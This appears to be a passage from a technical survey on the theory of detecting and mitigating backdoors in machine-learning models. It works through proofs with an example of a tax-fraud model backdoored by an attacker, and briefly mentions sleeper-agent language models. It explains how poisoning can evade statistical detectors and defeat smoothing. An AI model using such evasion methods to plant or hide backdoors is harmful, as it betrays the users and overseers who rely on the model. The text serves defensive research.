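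Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depend on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When recovering the rule amounted to solving a hard lattice-type problem, both stayed at chance. A defender who has reconstructed the rule can apply it to every incoming input. But in this argument the defender starts with labeled triggered inputs, which the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game does not have. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or with the randomness used in training.

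### Checking how deep a decision tree goes

Decision trees are simple enough that the defender can avoid learning altogether. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues' defense runs the tree once on the given input and flags the input if it reaches an unusually deep leaf, where depth is the number of different bits read along the way.

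This works because a small backdoor needs a deep leaf. Consider all the inputs that end up at the same leaf as x\* in both the clean tree and the backdoored tree. Both trees answer these inputs just as they answer x\*, so the trees disagree on all of them. If all inputs are equally likely, they make up at least a share

2^−(depth of x\* in f + depth of x\* in f\*)

of all inputs. This share can't exceed ε, so a tiny ε forces the two depths to add up to a large number. The clean tree was fixed before the draw of x\*, so x\* probably reaches a fairly shallow leaf there. The depth must therefore be in the backdoored tree.

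For trees with 1,000 leaves and a target of 99% confidence, the defender flags any leaf at depth 17 or more. A random input reaches such a leaf with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻¹⁷, or about 0.8%. The guarantee requires ε below one in 10 billion, so the depths of the leaves that x\* reaches in the clean and backdoored trees must add up to at least 34. If x\* reaches depth 16 or less in the clean tree, it must reach depth 18 or more in the backdoored one.

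A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but covers fewer backdoors. At most about one random input in a million reaches depth 30. With the threshold at that depth, the guarantee holds only for backdoors that change fewer than about two answers in a billion billion, because a backdoor that changes more answers can use a leaf too shallow to be flagged.

The defense needs no labeled examples and takes about as long as running the tree once, far less time than learning the tree. Christiano and colleagues call such defenses "mechanistic" because they are based on how the model arrives at its answer. But the proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which isn't true of tax filings and most other real data.

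Extending the idea to Boolean formulas is harder. Thomas Read found a counterexample to the obvious approach, which is to flag an input if it gives any gate a combination of values that would be very rare on a random input. The clean formula answers 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored formula also answers 1 when every bit except the last is 1, which changes the answer on a single input. Written plainly, the backdoored formula has a part that checks whether all bits except the last are 1, and with 31 bits this is true for about one random input in a billion. Read rearranged the formula, without changing any of its answers, so that every gate receives every combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. A defender might get around this by rewriting the formula before checking it. Whether efficient defenders can handle Boolean formulas of polynomial size in general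 is an open question.

### Ordinary inputs to a backdoored model

The agency would need an alarm that does more than win the game. Because the defender in the game never sees a backdoored model with an ordinary input, a method could win by recognizing backdoored models and rejecting every input to them. On Eve's model, this method would flag every filing, so the auditors wouldn't learn which taxpayers had paid her.

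The two defenses described above don't have this flaw, although the game allows it. In relearn-and-vote, the backdoored model is also in the class F and labels the examples, so the learning guarantee applies to it as it does to a clean model. The votes therefore reject its answer on a random input with probability at most 2d/m, the same bound as before. The leaf-depth check also avoids the flaw because the backdoored tree, too, has at most 1,000 leaves, so few random inputs reach a deep one.

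Even so, the guarantee in the example with VC dimension 1,000 allows a 1% false alarm rate, which may be too high for practical use when triggered filings are rare. The actual rate could be far lower.

### Detectors meant to work against any attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) contains a more pessimistic result for a detector with a different task and different information. The attacker replaces a share of the training data with records from a distribution she chooses, and the developer then trains a model on the mixture in the usual way. The detector receives the trained model and a set of clean records and must decide whether someone poisoned the training data. The same detector has to work for every pair of clean and poison distributions that are far apart.

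Pichler and colleagues prove limits on detection by assuming that the detector has the training data instead of the trained model, and the exact clean distribution instead of a sample. A real detector has less information, so the same limits apply to it. They show that when there are infinitely many possible records, every such detector does no better than guessing against some attack. When the number of possible records is finite, the detector needs a training set whose minimum size grows roughly with the square root of that number.

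The square root comes from the same arithmetic as the birthday problem. Suppose clean records are spread evenly over all possible records. The attacker picks a thousandth of the possible records at random and draws every poisoned record from those. Each poisoned record looks ordinary by itself, and the only clue is that some appear more than once. Repeats are unlikely until the number of poisoned records approaches the square root of the number of records she draws from.

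To keep its error rate at or below 10%, a universal detector would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images in the format of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small color images with a training set of 50,000. For data in the format of Adult, a table of census records, it would need at least a billion rows. Among the datasets that Pichler and colleagues list, only Iris, a small table of flower measurements, has a lower bound as small as ten rows.

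These numbers describe worst cases far from practice. A distribution spread evenly over all possible pixel patterns produces noise, not photographs. The theorem also requires only that the poison distribution differ from the clean one, not that a model trained on the mixture misbehave. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific scenarios, but conclude that a detector has to rely on some assumption about the data or the attack.

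One example is a detector that projects each training record onto a fixed direction to get a single number, then runs a standard statistical test for deviations from clean data. An attacker who knows the direction can shift the records and flip their labels so that the projected numbers keep the same distribution. With 150 records, half of them poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and raised no alarm, although the poison had moved the classifier's decision boundary.

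The result also holds for single inputs. Pichler and colleagues give the detector an additional input and ask whether that input carries a trigger. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, they include the case of an ordinary input to a backdoored model. Suppose the model is clean half the time, backdoored with an ordinary input a quarter of the time, and backdoored with a triggered input the remaining quarter. With infinitely many possible records, no universal detector can guarantee an error rate below 25%, the same rate as never flagging anything.

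This does not contradict the theorem about VC dimension, because the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game knows that the clean model belongs to a limited class F. If F contained every possible function, its VC dimension d would equal the number of possible inputs. With all inputs equally likely, changing the answer on one of them would make ε equal to 1/d, and the attacker who labels inputs by coin flips would limit the defender to about 50%. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) similarly shows that, without structural information about the training data, a backdoor planted in it is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

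## Proofs about getting correct outputs without finding the backdoor

A defender who only wants correct outputs, without determining whether the model has a backdoor, still has to assume something about the data. In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues presented mitigators that work when the true labels follow a simple enough pattern (published at the STOC theory conference in 2025). The supplied model must be accurate on average, but the mitigators assume nothing else about what the supplier did to it.

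The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that are usually right. Take a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, so that results wrap around at n like hours on a clock. P gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which. To add x and y, pick a random number u and make three calls:

1. ask P for x + u
2. ask P for y − u
3. ask P to add the two results

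The two u's cancel. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 45 and u = 80, the calls return 17, 65 and 82, and 82 is 37 + 45. All three calls are right about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. To make the result more reliable, we can repeat this with a fresh u each time and take a majority vote. The chance that fewer than half of the rounds are right is about 1% with 101 rounds and about one in a million with 401.

The procedure doesn't search for P's errors. It makes the same kind of calls whether or not P gets 37 + 45 wrong, and it almost never submits that sum. It replaces one question, which P might always get wrong, with random questions that P usually gets right. Problems that allow this are called randomly self-reducible. If P had no errors, the procedure would still return correct outputs, but its user wouldn't learn that P was error-free.

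An attacker would not scatter the errors at random, however. Every round calls P with x as the first number, so Eve could ruin all additions that start with 37 by corrupting 1% of the possible sums. A defense against backdoors has to choose its queries so that each one, taken alone, is equally likely to be any possible input. Then Eve could not control a particular answer by corrupting a small set of inputs.

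### What a secure mitigator guarantees

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make their two requirements, accurate and canonical output, precise as follows. Let D be the distribution of real inputs and their true labels, and let the defender choose a canonical distribution of clean models for each D, such as whatever honest training would produce. A mitigator is secure if two things hold for every supplied model with an error rate of at most ε₀ on D:

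- the mitigator's output has nearly the same distribution as the canonical one, with a gap that is negligible in a security parameter s
- the output's own error rate is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability

"Every supplied model" includes honest models, models with undetectable backdoors, and models with backdoors nobody has invented yet. Alam and Saalmann state the first condition using a simulator that has access to the data but never to the supplied model. The simulator's answers must be nearly indistinguishable from the mitigator's.

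How close the output must be to a canonical model's depends on the kind of label. The strongest version of this requirement uses total variation distance, so that no test can distinguish the output from a canonical model's. A weaker version, for numerical labels, requires the answer to be within a margin δ of the canonical one at every input. Eve may still be able to change an answer within that margin.

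The mitigator guarantees only that Eve did not influence the answer, so if the canonical model misjudges an honest taxpayer's filing, the mitigator will too. The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game has a harder task in this respect, because flagging a trigger amounts to working out what the clean model would have answered on it. In the mitigation setting, nature fixes the data distribution and the attacker can pick the input, which is the reverse of their game. A secure mitigator therefore protects the agency even if Eve searches for the filings that are easiest to tamper with.

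The guarantee requires the supplied model to be accurate, which the defender can check with on the order of 1/ε₀² labeled examples. It also requires D to belong to a particular family, such as distributions whose labels are close to a linear function. For some families a few examples might be enough to test this, but in general the defender has to rely on prior knowledge. This assumption about D is the only security assumption, and it fails if Eve can influence the true labels or the examples that the defender trusts.

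### Correcting an answer with a line through the input

Polynomials show how a defender can make every query look random. Alam and Saalmann describe the method for arithmetic modulo a prime, where it is called Reed–Muller local decoding. Suppose the true label of an input (x₁, x₂) is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ + 3 (modulo 101).

The defender knows only that f is a polynomial of degree at most 2. Eve's model M is wrong on at most one-ninth of the 101² = 10,201 possible inputs, and she chose which ones. The defender wants the label of x\* = (4, 7), where M may well be wrong.

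1. Draw a random direction, say b = (10, 20).
2. Query M at three points on the line through x\* in that direction: x\* + b = (14, 27), x\* + 2b = (24, 47) and x\* + 3b = (34, 67). If M is right at all three, it returns 78, 20 and 59.
3. Along this line, f is an ordinary quadratic p(t) in one variable, and three values determine a quadratic. Its value at x\*, where t = 0, is

p(0) = 3·p(1) − 3·p(2) + p(3) = 234 − 60 + 59 = 233,

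which is 31 modulo 101. The formula for f gives the same answer, since 4·7 + 3 = 31.

Because b is random, each of the three points is equally likely to be any of the 10,201 inputs, whatever x\* is. M therefore has at most a one-in-nine chance of being wrong on each point, and is right on all three at least two-thirds of the time. A majority vote over 101 rounds, which takes 303 queries, fails less than once in 1,000 times. This bound holds even if Eve corrupts x\* and everything near it.

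The saving grows with the number of variables. A general quadratic in 1,000 variables has 501,501 coefficients, and learning them takes at least about that many random examples. The mitigator still needs only 303 queries, plus the labeled examples used to check M's accuracy. For polynomials of degree d, it queries d + 1 points per round and tolerates errors on up to 1/(3(d + 1)) of the inputs.

### Real-valued inputs

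Evenly spaced points on a line no longer work for models that take real numbers as inputs, as most do, because the points can fall outside the domain and their distribution depends on x\*, which the attacker may have chosen. For their mitigators, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region, such as a ball. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 20 dimensions, only about a millionth of the volume is within half a radius of the center.

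In their solution, the mitigator picks a random point x in the region and follows the ray from x\* through x to the boundary. It then picks further points on that ray, at a distance r from x\* with probability density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of dimensions. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region. If the function is linear, its values at two points determine its values along the ray, so the mitigator can extrapolate back to x\*. The mitigator repeats this over many rounds and takes the median of the estimates to remove the effect of corrupted points.

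| True labels are close to | Output | Trusted labeled examples | Queries to the supplied model | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n numbers | One label | None | Proportional to s, whatever n is | Examples at least proportional to n |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | One label | None | (d + 1)·s | n^Ω(d) examples |
| A function of n bits whose parities all have weight at least τ (explained below) | A whole model | About s/τ², divided by the allowed extra error | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | For decision trees of depth log n, about n^(log n) time with the standard method |

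The largest reduction is in labeled examples, but the supplied model must be very precise. In the linear case, the model must be within δ/(20n) of the true label on at least 99% of inputs for the mitigator to be within δ on all of them. Suppose the agency wants to estimate unreported income from 1,000 entries on a filing, with errors of up to $1,000. Eve's model would have to be within five cents on 99% of filings. The mitigator would make at most 6,400 queries per filing and exceed the $1,000 margin less than once in 5,000 times.

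Extrapolation loses precision because the sampled points are usually close together and far from x\*, so a small error at either one tilts the line and becomes a large error at x\*. Eve can fully control the answer within the margin δ. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give a version that uses labeled examples to estimate and subtract the bias she introduced. If the noise in the true labels is symmetric and independent of the input, this version is right on average at every input, so she can't systematically raise or lower one taxpayer's figure. The theorem also gives a smaller margin, but with the constants in the proof, its bound on the chance of missing that margin is meaningless unless there are more than about 10¹⁷ labeled examples.

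Polynomials magnify errors much more. For degree 2 and only 10 variables, the supplied model has to be about 41 million times as precise as the answer that the theorem guarantees. That factor may be far from the best possible, but some loss is unavoidable if the answer must match the true function everywhere. For example, suppose a model always answers 0 on a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions. The true function could be 0 everywhere, or it could be 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the center. These functions differ by 1 at the center, but they are within 0.01 of each other on all but about one part in 10²² of the ball, because nearly every point is close to the surface. The model is accurate almost everywhere in both cases, so the defender can't use it to determine the right answer at the center.

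### Rebuilding a whole model

The global mitigator handles functions of n bits, each written as +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some set of the bits. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a function τ-heavy if every parity in its sum has a weight of at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits are τ-heavy.

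The mitigator first runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the supplied model to find the parities with large weights. It then discards the model and uses trusted labeled examples to estimate the weight of each parity it found.

Eve can't influence the list, because any sufficiently accurate model has nearly the right weights. Under the theorem's conditions, each weight in her model is within τ/3 of the corresponding weight in the τ-heavy function. A weight of τ or more in that function is therefore at least 2τ/3 in her model, and a weight of zero is at most τ/3. A cutoff between these values gives the same list for every sufficiently accurate model. The new model depends only on the list and the trusted examples, so its distribution is almost exactly canonical.

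Finding the list is the hard part of learning from scratch. For a decision tree of depth 10 on 1,000 bits, there are more than 10²³ sets of 10 bits to consider. Theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn trees of depth log n from random examples alone, even when the function depends on only log n bits. The mitigator takes polynomial time because it can choose which inputs to query the model on.

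But the accuracy requirement is severe here too. With yes-or-no labels, the model's error rate can be at most (τ/12)². No yes-or-no function has τ above 1, so the theorem never covers a classifier that is wrong on more than about 0.7% of inputs, and Eve's fraud model is wrong on 10%. For a decision tree of depth 3, τ can be as small as 1/4, and the model may be wrong on at most one input in 2,304. The true labels must also be this close to a τ-heavy function. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that their technique fails once the squared error reaches τ², because Eve could then leave out a parity of her choice.

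### Why mitigation needs structure

Mitigation can require fewer resources than retraining only if queries to the supplied model are more useful than random labeled examples. The best case for the defender is an honest supplier whose model always gives the true label. Feldman proved in 2009 that even then, queries bring essentially no benefit to a learner that has to work for every distribution of inputs.

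The proof takes a random sample and treats it as the whole population. The learner has every label in that population, so it can look up the answers to all its own queries. Since the algorithm works for every distribution, it works for this one, and what it learns carries over to the real population if the sample is large enough. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues conclude that secure mitigation cannot be "distribution free".

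This argument fails when the algorithm has to work only for uniformly distributed inputs, because a sample is far from uniform over the whole domain. Queries can then make the problem much easier. For example, cryptographers believe that finding a hidden parity from random examples with noisy labels is infeasible, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds it easily with queries.

Uniform inputs are not sufficient either. Suppose the true label of every input is an independent coin flip. The label of one input then provides no information about any other, so a mitigator can only build a lookup table and guess the labels that aren't in it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a learner with about 2(k + q) random examples does at least as well as a mitigator that uses k examples and q queries. This bound applies to black-box mitigators, and they note that Christiano and colleagues' construction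 with obfuscated programs shows something similar for defenders who can read the weights. They leave open whether white-box access would help with more structured data.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues followed their undetectability proofs with a repair that does not need the true labels to have a global formula. It uses randomized smoothing, which other researchers had developed as a defense against adversarial examples. Smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common label, or the average if the output is a number. The noise would scramble the signature that Eve writes into a customer's filing, so the signature backdoor would usually not activate.

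Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far the protection extends. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the most common label. The smoothed model then gives that same label to every input within a distance

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, R is about 0.64 if 90% of the noisy copies agree, 1.16 if 99% agree, and only 0.01 if 51% agree. If Eve's alteration moves a filing by less than R, the smoothed model treats the altered filing exactly as it treats the original.

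A larger σ can widen this radius, but it also obscures real differences between inputs and pushes p toward one-half. With enough noise, the smoothed model gives every input the same label.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyze models whose outputs are numbers between −1 and 1. They show that the smoothed outputs at two inputs differ by at most about 3.84/σ times the distance between the inputs. This holds for any model, including one Eve designed maliciously. A separate bound limits the loss of accuracy to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of coordinates and L limits how fast the true label can change as the input changes. This bound also assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over some region. A defender who doubts these conditions can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on test data. The number of noisy copies needed does not grow with d, and 1,000 copies are enough to estimate the average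 to within 0.1 with about 98.7% confidence.

They also warn that the defender has to know roughly how large Eve's alterations are. If she knows σ, she can make larger alterations, or protect her signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise. She may be able to plant a backdoor that disappears only when the defender adds so much noise that the model is useless on ordinary filings.

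Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Smoothing assumes that the model is right on most inputs near x\*, but Eve can corrupt the whole neighborhood. If she makes the model pass one favored taxpayer's fraudulent filing and every filing close to it, all the noisy copies would get the same wrong label. Then p would be close to 1, and smoothing would certify the wrong answer with a large radius. The model's measured accuracy would barely change, because in 100 dimensions a ball with half the radius of the full domain contains about one part in 10³⁰ of it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker who can only poison the training data can defeat smoothing too.

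This is consistent with the 2022 theorem because the two papers define a backdoor differently. In the 2022 definition, a backdoor lets someone with the key change the output by slightly changing the input, and smoothing prevents that for changes well below σ. The 2024 definition covers any malicious choice among accurate models, including a secret whitelist that works without altering a filing. An agency worried about customers buying small alterations can get some protection from smoothing, with no assumption about the supplied model. To protect against a whitelist as well, it needs queries spread over the whole domain, which requires true labels with enough structure to connect distant inputs.

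Neither approach has a comparable guarantee for language models. Alam and Saalmann list as open questions whether defenders could combine the two, and whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful sense. Current repairs for language models, such as fine-tuning and pruning, do not have proofs of this kind, and some also depend on detection. For example, the method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits a language model's weights to remove a backdoor, but only after the defender has identified the trigger and how the attacker inserts it.

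## When solving one goal solves another, and when it does not

A defender can sometimes get correct answers from a backdoored model even when no efficient test can tell it from a clean one. This is possible because correcting outputs and finding a backdoored model differ in what the defender receives, what the defender must output, and what the proofs assume.

A proof that one goal is impossible usually leaves out something that a defender with another goal can use. Only a defender at runtime has a triggered input and can check how it interacts with the model Eve backdoored. Finding a backdoored model requires determining whether someone tampered with it in the past. A mitigator doesn't need to know that, but it has to produce a label, perhaps one of thousands. The undetectability proofs assume almost nothing about the data, while mitigators rely on the labels of different inputs being related.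 Some solutions and impossibility proofs do carry over from one goal to another.

### From a verdict on the model to a flag on an input

If the agency had a reliable test for backdoored models, it could play the runtime game that Christiano and colleagues devised without looking at the input, by rejecting whenever the test returns "backdoored". The game pairs the clean model with an ordinary input and the backdoored model with its trigger, so judging the model correctly also means judging the pair correctly. If the test wrongly flags a fraction *a* of clean models and misses a fraction *b* of backdoored ones, the agency wins with probability 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2. With *a* = 2% and *b* = 10%, that is 94%.

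An impossibility proof for the runtime game therefore also applies at the model level. No efficient defender can win the game against the obfuscated circuits described earlier. If an efficient model-level test worked on those circuits, the agency could use it to win, so no such test exists.

The reverse is false. In the 20-bit example, flagging triggered inputs was easy, but telling whether the model was backdoored was impossible. The same holds for longer inputs. Each of these models can be written as a decision tree that compares the input with the exception bit by bit and answers 0 at the first mismatch. For n-bit inputs, the tree has n + 1 leaves, and Christiano and colleagues' leaf-depth check covers trees this small.

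Running an input-level detector on random filings is a poor way for the agency to learn whether the model is backdoored when ε is small, because a random filing activates the backdoor with probability at most ε. If ε is one in a million, the agency would need about a million random filings to expect a single trigger, and a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms on them. In the 20-bit example, even a perfect search would not show whether the model is backdoored, because the clean model has an exception too.

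Even a defender who can recognize every backdoored model may be unable to tell which inputs are triggered. Suppose Eve obfuscates her tampered models but carelessly gives them a different version number from her honest ones. The agency can recognize a tampered model by its version number, but it can't find the triggered filings.

This follows from the proof for obfuscated circuits. Without the version number, no efficient defender can tell the backdoored model paired with its trigger from the clean model paired with a random input. The defender therefore can't tell the two models apart on their own, or when each is paired with an independent random input. So the defender also can't tell whether the backdoored model is paired with its trigger or with a random input, and adding the same version number in both cases doesn't help. The agency would know not to buy the model, but if it had already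 used the model for a year, it could not work out which filings came from Eve's customers.

### From a flag to the right answer

On triggered inputs, the backdoored model always gives a different label from the clean model. If there are only two labels, a correct flag therefore also identifies the clean model's label, which is the opposite one. For example, if Eve's model passes a filing and a reliable detector flags it, the clean model would have marked it as fraud. The relearn-and-vote defense works in the other direction. It predicts the clean model's label and flags the input if the backdoored model's label differs.

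Flipping flagged answers helps, however, only if most of the flags are correct. If one filing in 100,000 contains the trigger and the detector has a 1% false alarm rate, flipping every flagged answer would correct one answer and spoil about 1,000. The agency's answers would then match the clean model's on about 99% of filings, down from 99.999% without flipping. With such a detector, it is better to send the flagged filings to auditors.

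With more than two labels, flagging an input rules out only the label the model gave it. In a variant of the 20-bit example, the clean answer can be lost altogether. The clean model is a table that gives each of the 1,048,576 inputs one of 1,000 ordinary labels at random, except for one randomly chosen input *a*, which gets the label "exempt". The attacker moves "exempt" to a random trigger *t*, overwriting its clean label, and gives *a* an ordinary label at random.

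A defender who flags every "exempt" answer catches the trigger and almost never raises a false alarm. But the table no longer records *t*'s original label, and the other entries are independent of it, so a guess at that label is right once in 1,000 times. Model-level detection also fails, because clean and backdoored tables have the same distribution.

Free text is further from the two-label case than any table, because flagging a prompt gives little idea of what the clean reply would have been. The operator can always refuse to answer, though. Researchers similarly found that they could flag triggered inputs to language models known as sleeper agents but failed to remove the backdoor.

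### When nearby inputs supply the answer

In the random table, the clean label can't be recovered because no input's label depends on any other's. If nearby inputs usually share a label, flagging can be used to recover the correct label, no matter how many labels there are. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves this for adversarial examples.

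Tramèr's detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an input x at distance ε (here a bound on the size of the alteration, not a disagreement rate) if it labels x correctly and if, for every altered version within distance ε, it either rejects the version or still labels it correctly. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and resists alterations half as large. Given a possibly altered input x′, it works as follows:

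1. Run the detector on x′. If the detector accepts it, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search all inputs within distance ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.

If the attacker moved x by at most ε/2, the search always finds an input the detector accepts, because x itself is in range and is accepted. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, and the detector correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance, so the returned label is correct.

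Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the three, the receiver gets a mix such as 011 and knows that something went wrong. But the receiver can reliably recover the original bit only if noise flipped at most one, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer.

The conversion also works in the other direction. A classifier that resists alterations up to ε/2 yields a detector that resists alterations up to ε. The detector rejects an input if any other input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If it accepted an altered input with the wrong label, the input halfway between the altered one and the original would have the same wrong label. But that halfway input is at most ε/2 from the original, where the classifier should be right. The detector may also reject unaltered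 inputs that are close to a decision boundary.

Both conversions need an exhaustive search that nobody can carry out for a neural network, so Tramèr offers them as a way to check claims, not as practical defenses. Neither conversion needs extra training data, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A surprisingly good detector would therefore imply a surprisingly good classifier. On CIFAR-10, a defense that catches or correctly labels 90% of images under alterations of up to 8/255 per color value would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255. At the time, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%.

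Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than any that researchers had built. None of the papers mentioned this implication, and later evaluations completely broke many of the detectors.

Some backdoors also work through small alterations, such as writing "E" for "East" in an address. If a detector were robust for Eve's model against alterations up to some size, it could be turned into a classifier that is robust against alterations half as large, given unlimited computing power. The theorem doesn't help against a secret whitelist, because Tramèr's definition requires the right label on the unaltered input, and Eve's model is wrong about a favored taxpayer's filing before anyone alters it. Even where the theorem applies, detection may be fast and correction slow, since the classifier built from the detector may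 take far too long to run.

### From a corrected answer to a flag

A defender who has a mitigator seems to have a detector too. If each input has a single right answer, the defender can run both the supplied model and the mitigator and flag any input on which their answers differ. On a triggered input, the mitigator gives the right answer and the model gives the wrong one, so the defender flags it.

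Flagging inputs on which the supplied model and the mitigator disagree also flags ordinary mistakes. Suppose the supplied model is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs and the mitigator on 2%. If they never make a mistake on the same input, they disagree on 3% of inputs. If the mitigator makes all of the model's mistakes plus some of its own, they still disagree on 1%. If a trigger appears once in a million inputs, the comparison therefore raises between 10,000 and 30,000 false alarms for every real one. If their mistakes never overlap, the two error rates would have to add up to about one in a million for real alarms to be about as common as false ones.

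A better comparison does not always solve this. Suppose the right label of a 1,000-bit input is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some secret set are 1, and 0 otherwise. An honest supplier's model is wrong on a random 1% of inputs, and the agency can only query the model. To find the right label of x, the mitigator draws a random 1,000-bit string u and flips the bits of x wherever u has a 1. It queries the model on the result and on u, and returns 0 if the two answers agree and 1 if they differ. This is correct whenever the model is right on both queries, which happens at least 98% of the time. A majority vote over 21 rounds is almost never wrong.

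Now suppose that Eve's model has the same kind of random errors, plus one more on her customer's filing. The mitigator corrects this error along with the others. But even if the agency knows every right answer, it can see only that the model is wrong about this filing, as it is about 1% of all filings. Each of the wrong answers is equally likely to be the one that Eve sold. A detector therefore has to flag all the wrong answers to catch every trigger, and half of them to catch half of the triggers.

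A defender who flagged every wrong answer would still win Christiano and colleagues' game 99.5% of the time, because half of the rounds involve a trigger.

A mitigator also returns a canonical model's answer, which may differ from the answer of the model Eve would have delivered if she had been honest. Two untampered models that are each wrong on 10% of filings can disagree on up to 20% of them, so disagreement with the canonical answer is weak evidence of tampering.

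In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved a theorem comparing detection and mitigation of adversarial inputs. In their setting, an honest trainer publishes a model f and may keep some information private. An attacker studies f and sends a batch of inputs. In detection, the defender either flags the batch or accepts f's answers. In mitigation, the defender can replace f's answers with better ones and may also flag the batch. A defense succeeds if it rarely flags ordinary batches and, with high probability, the answers in any batch it doesn't flag have an error rate of at most a small ε.

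For classification, where each input has one right answer, they proved that a defense by detection exists exactly when a defense by mitigation does. Turning detection into mitigation is easy, because the defender can return f's answers together with the flag. This works only because their definition of mitigation lets the defender flag a batch instead of answering it correctly. The mitigators of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues must always answer.

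A defender can turn mitigation into detection by flagging a batch if the mitigator flags it, or if the mitigator's answers differ from f's on more than 4ε of the inputs. On an ordinary batch, the mitigator and f each have an error rate of at most 2ε with high probability, so they differ on at most 4ε of the inputs. If the attacker sends a batch on which f is wrong more than 7ε of the time, either the mitigator flags it or at most 3ε of the mitigator's answers are wrong. In the second case, the mitigator differs from f on more than 4ε of the inputs, so the defender flags the batch. Unlike Tramèr's conversion, this one is efficient and sets no limit on how much the attacker may alter an input.

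This is consistent with the arithmetic above because the theorem concerns the error rate of a whole batch. With ε = 1% and a batch of 10,000 filings, the alarm goes off only above 400 disagreements, and the guarantee covers only attacks that cause more than 700 wrong answers. A single triggered filing would go unnoticed. Gluch and Goldwasser also assume an honest trainer, and they note that it is unclear whether the equivalence holds if the trainer may be an adversary.

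### Tasks with many valid answers

The comparison fails when an input has many valid answers. Two honest language models asked to draft a letter to a taxpayer will almost certainly write different letters, and both may be fine. A defender who flagged every difference would flag nearly every input. Gluch and Goldwasser showed that for some generative tasks no detection method works, although mitigation is possible.

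Their proof uses an artificial task, which they built from cryptographic tools:

- Each input has a level, and a valid answer is a string of the same kind at a higher level. An input at level k needs an answer at level k + √k or above.
- Reaching a high level takes data. A string at level k contains a short proof that whoever made it held k different digital signatures. Signatures come only from examples of the task, and nobody can forge one. The proof does not reveal the signatures, so collecting high-level strings does not help anyone make a higher one.
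- Half of the ordinary inputs are encrypted, in a way that allows computation on them without decrypting them. A model can therefore answer an encrypted input without learning its level.
- Ordinary inputs have low levels. Only about one in a million is above level 20.

The attacker gives the published model f a level-1 input, then feeds each answer back to f as a new input until f fails. Each round raises the level. If f can handle inputs up to level 1,250, she needs at most about 75 rounds to exceed it. She encrypts the string that f could not answer and submits it. To match the usual mix of inputs, she sends an ordinary unencrypted input half of the time.

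A defender would immediately notice an unencrypted input at level 1,250. Once it is encrypted, no efficient defender can tell it apart from other encrypted inputs, so a detector that flags it must flag ordinary encrypted inputs just as often. The detector can't check f's answer either, because the answer is also encrypted. The attacker uses a special encryption scheme that lets her decrypt the answers to her own inputs, so she can confirm beforehand that f fails on them.

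The mitigator succeeds because it answers after the attacker has chosen her input, and it can use data she has never seen. A trainer with 10,000 examples could publish a model that works up to level 1,250 and keep 2,500 signatures private. An attacker who has seen at most 2,500 examples cannot produce an input above level 2,500, so the hardest input she can send needs an answer at level 2,500 + √2,500 = 2,550. When an input arrives, the mitigator collects 50 new signatures from fresh examples, adds them to the 2,500 the trainer kept, and returns a proof of 2,550 signatures, computing under the encryption if necessary. It does this for every input, without identifying which ones are attacks.

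The theorem proves that detection can be impossible where mitigation is possible. In general, a mitigator for a model trained on K examples needs only about √K fresh ones. Detection fails even if the detector can use far more examples than the trainer did and the attacker uses only a fixed number. The theorem assumes that the cryptographic tools exist, and nobody would train a model on its task for its own sake. It does not show how often detection is impossible but mitigation possible in practice.

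A revised version of the paper appeared under a new title in October 2026. It keeps the main conclusion that Gluch and Goldwasser announced in April 2025, but now requires a detector only to flag the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from ordinary ones. This strengthens the proof that no detector works.

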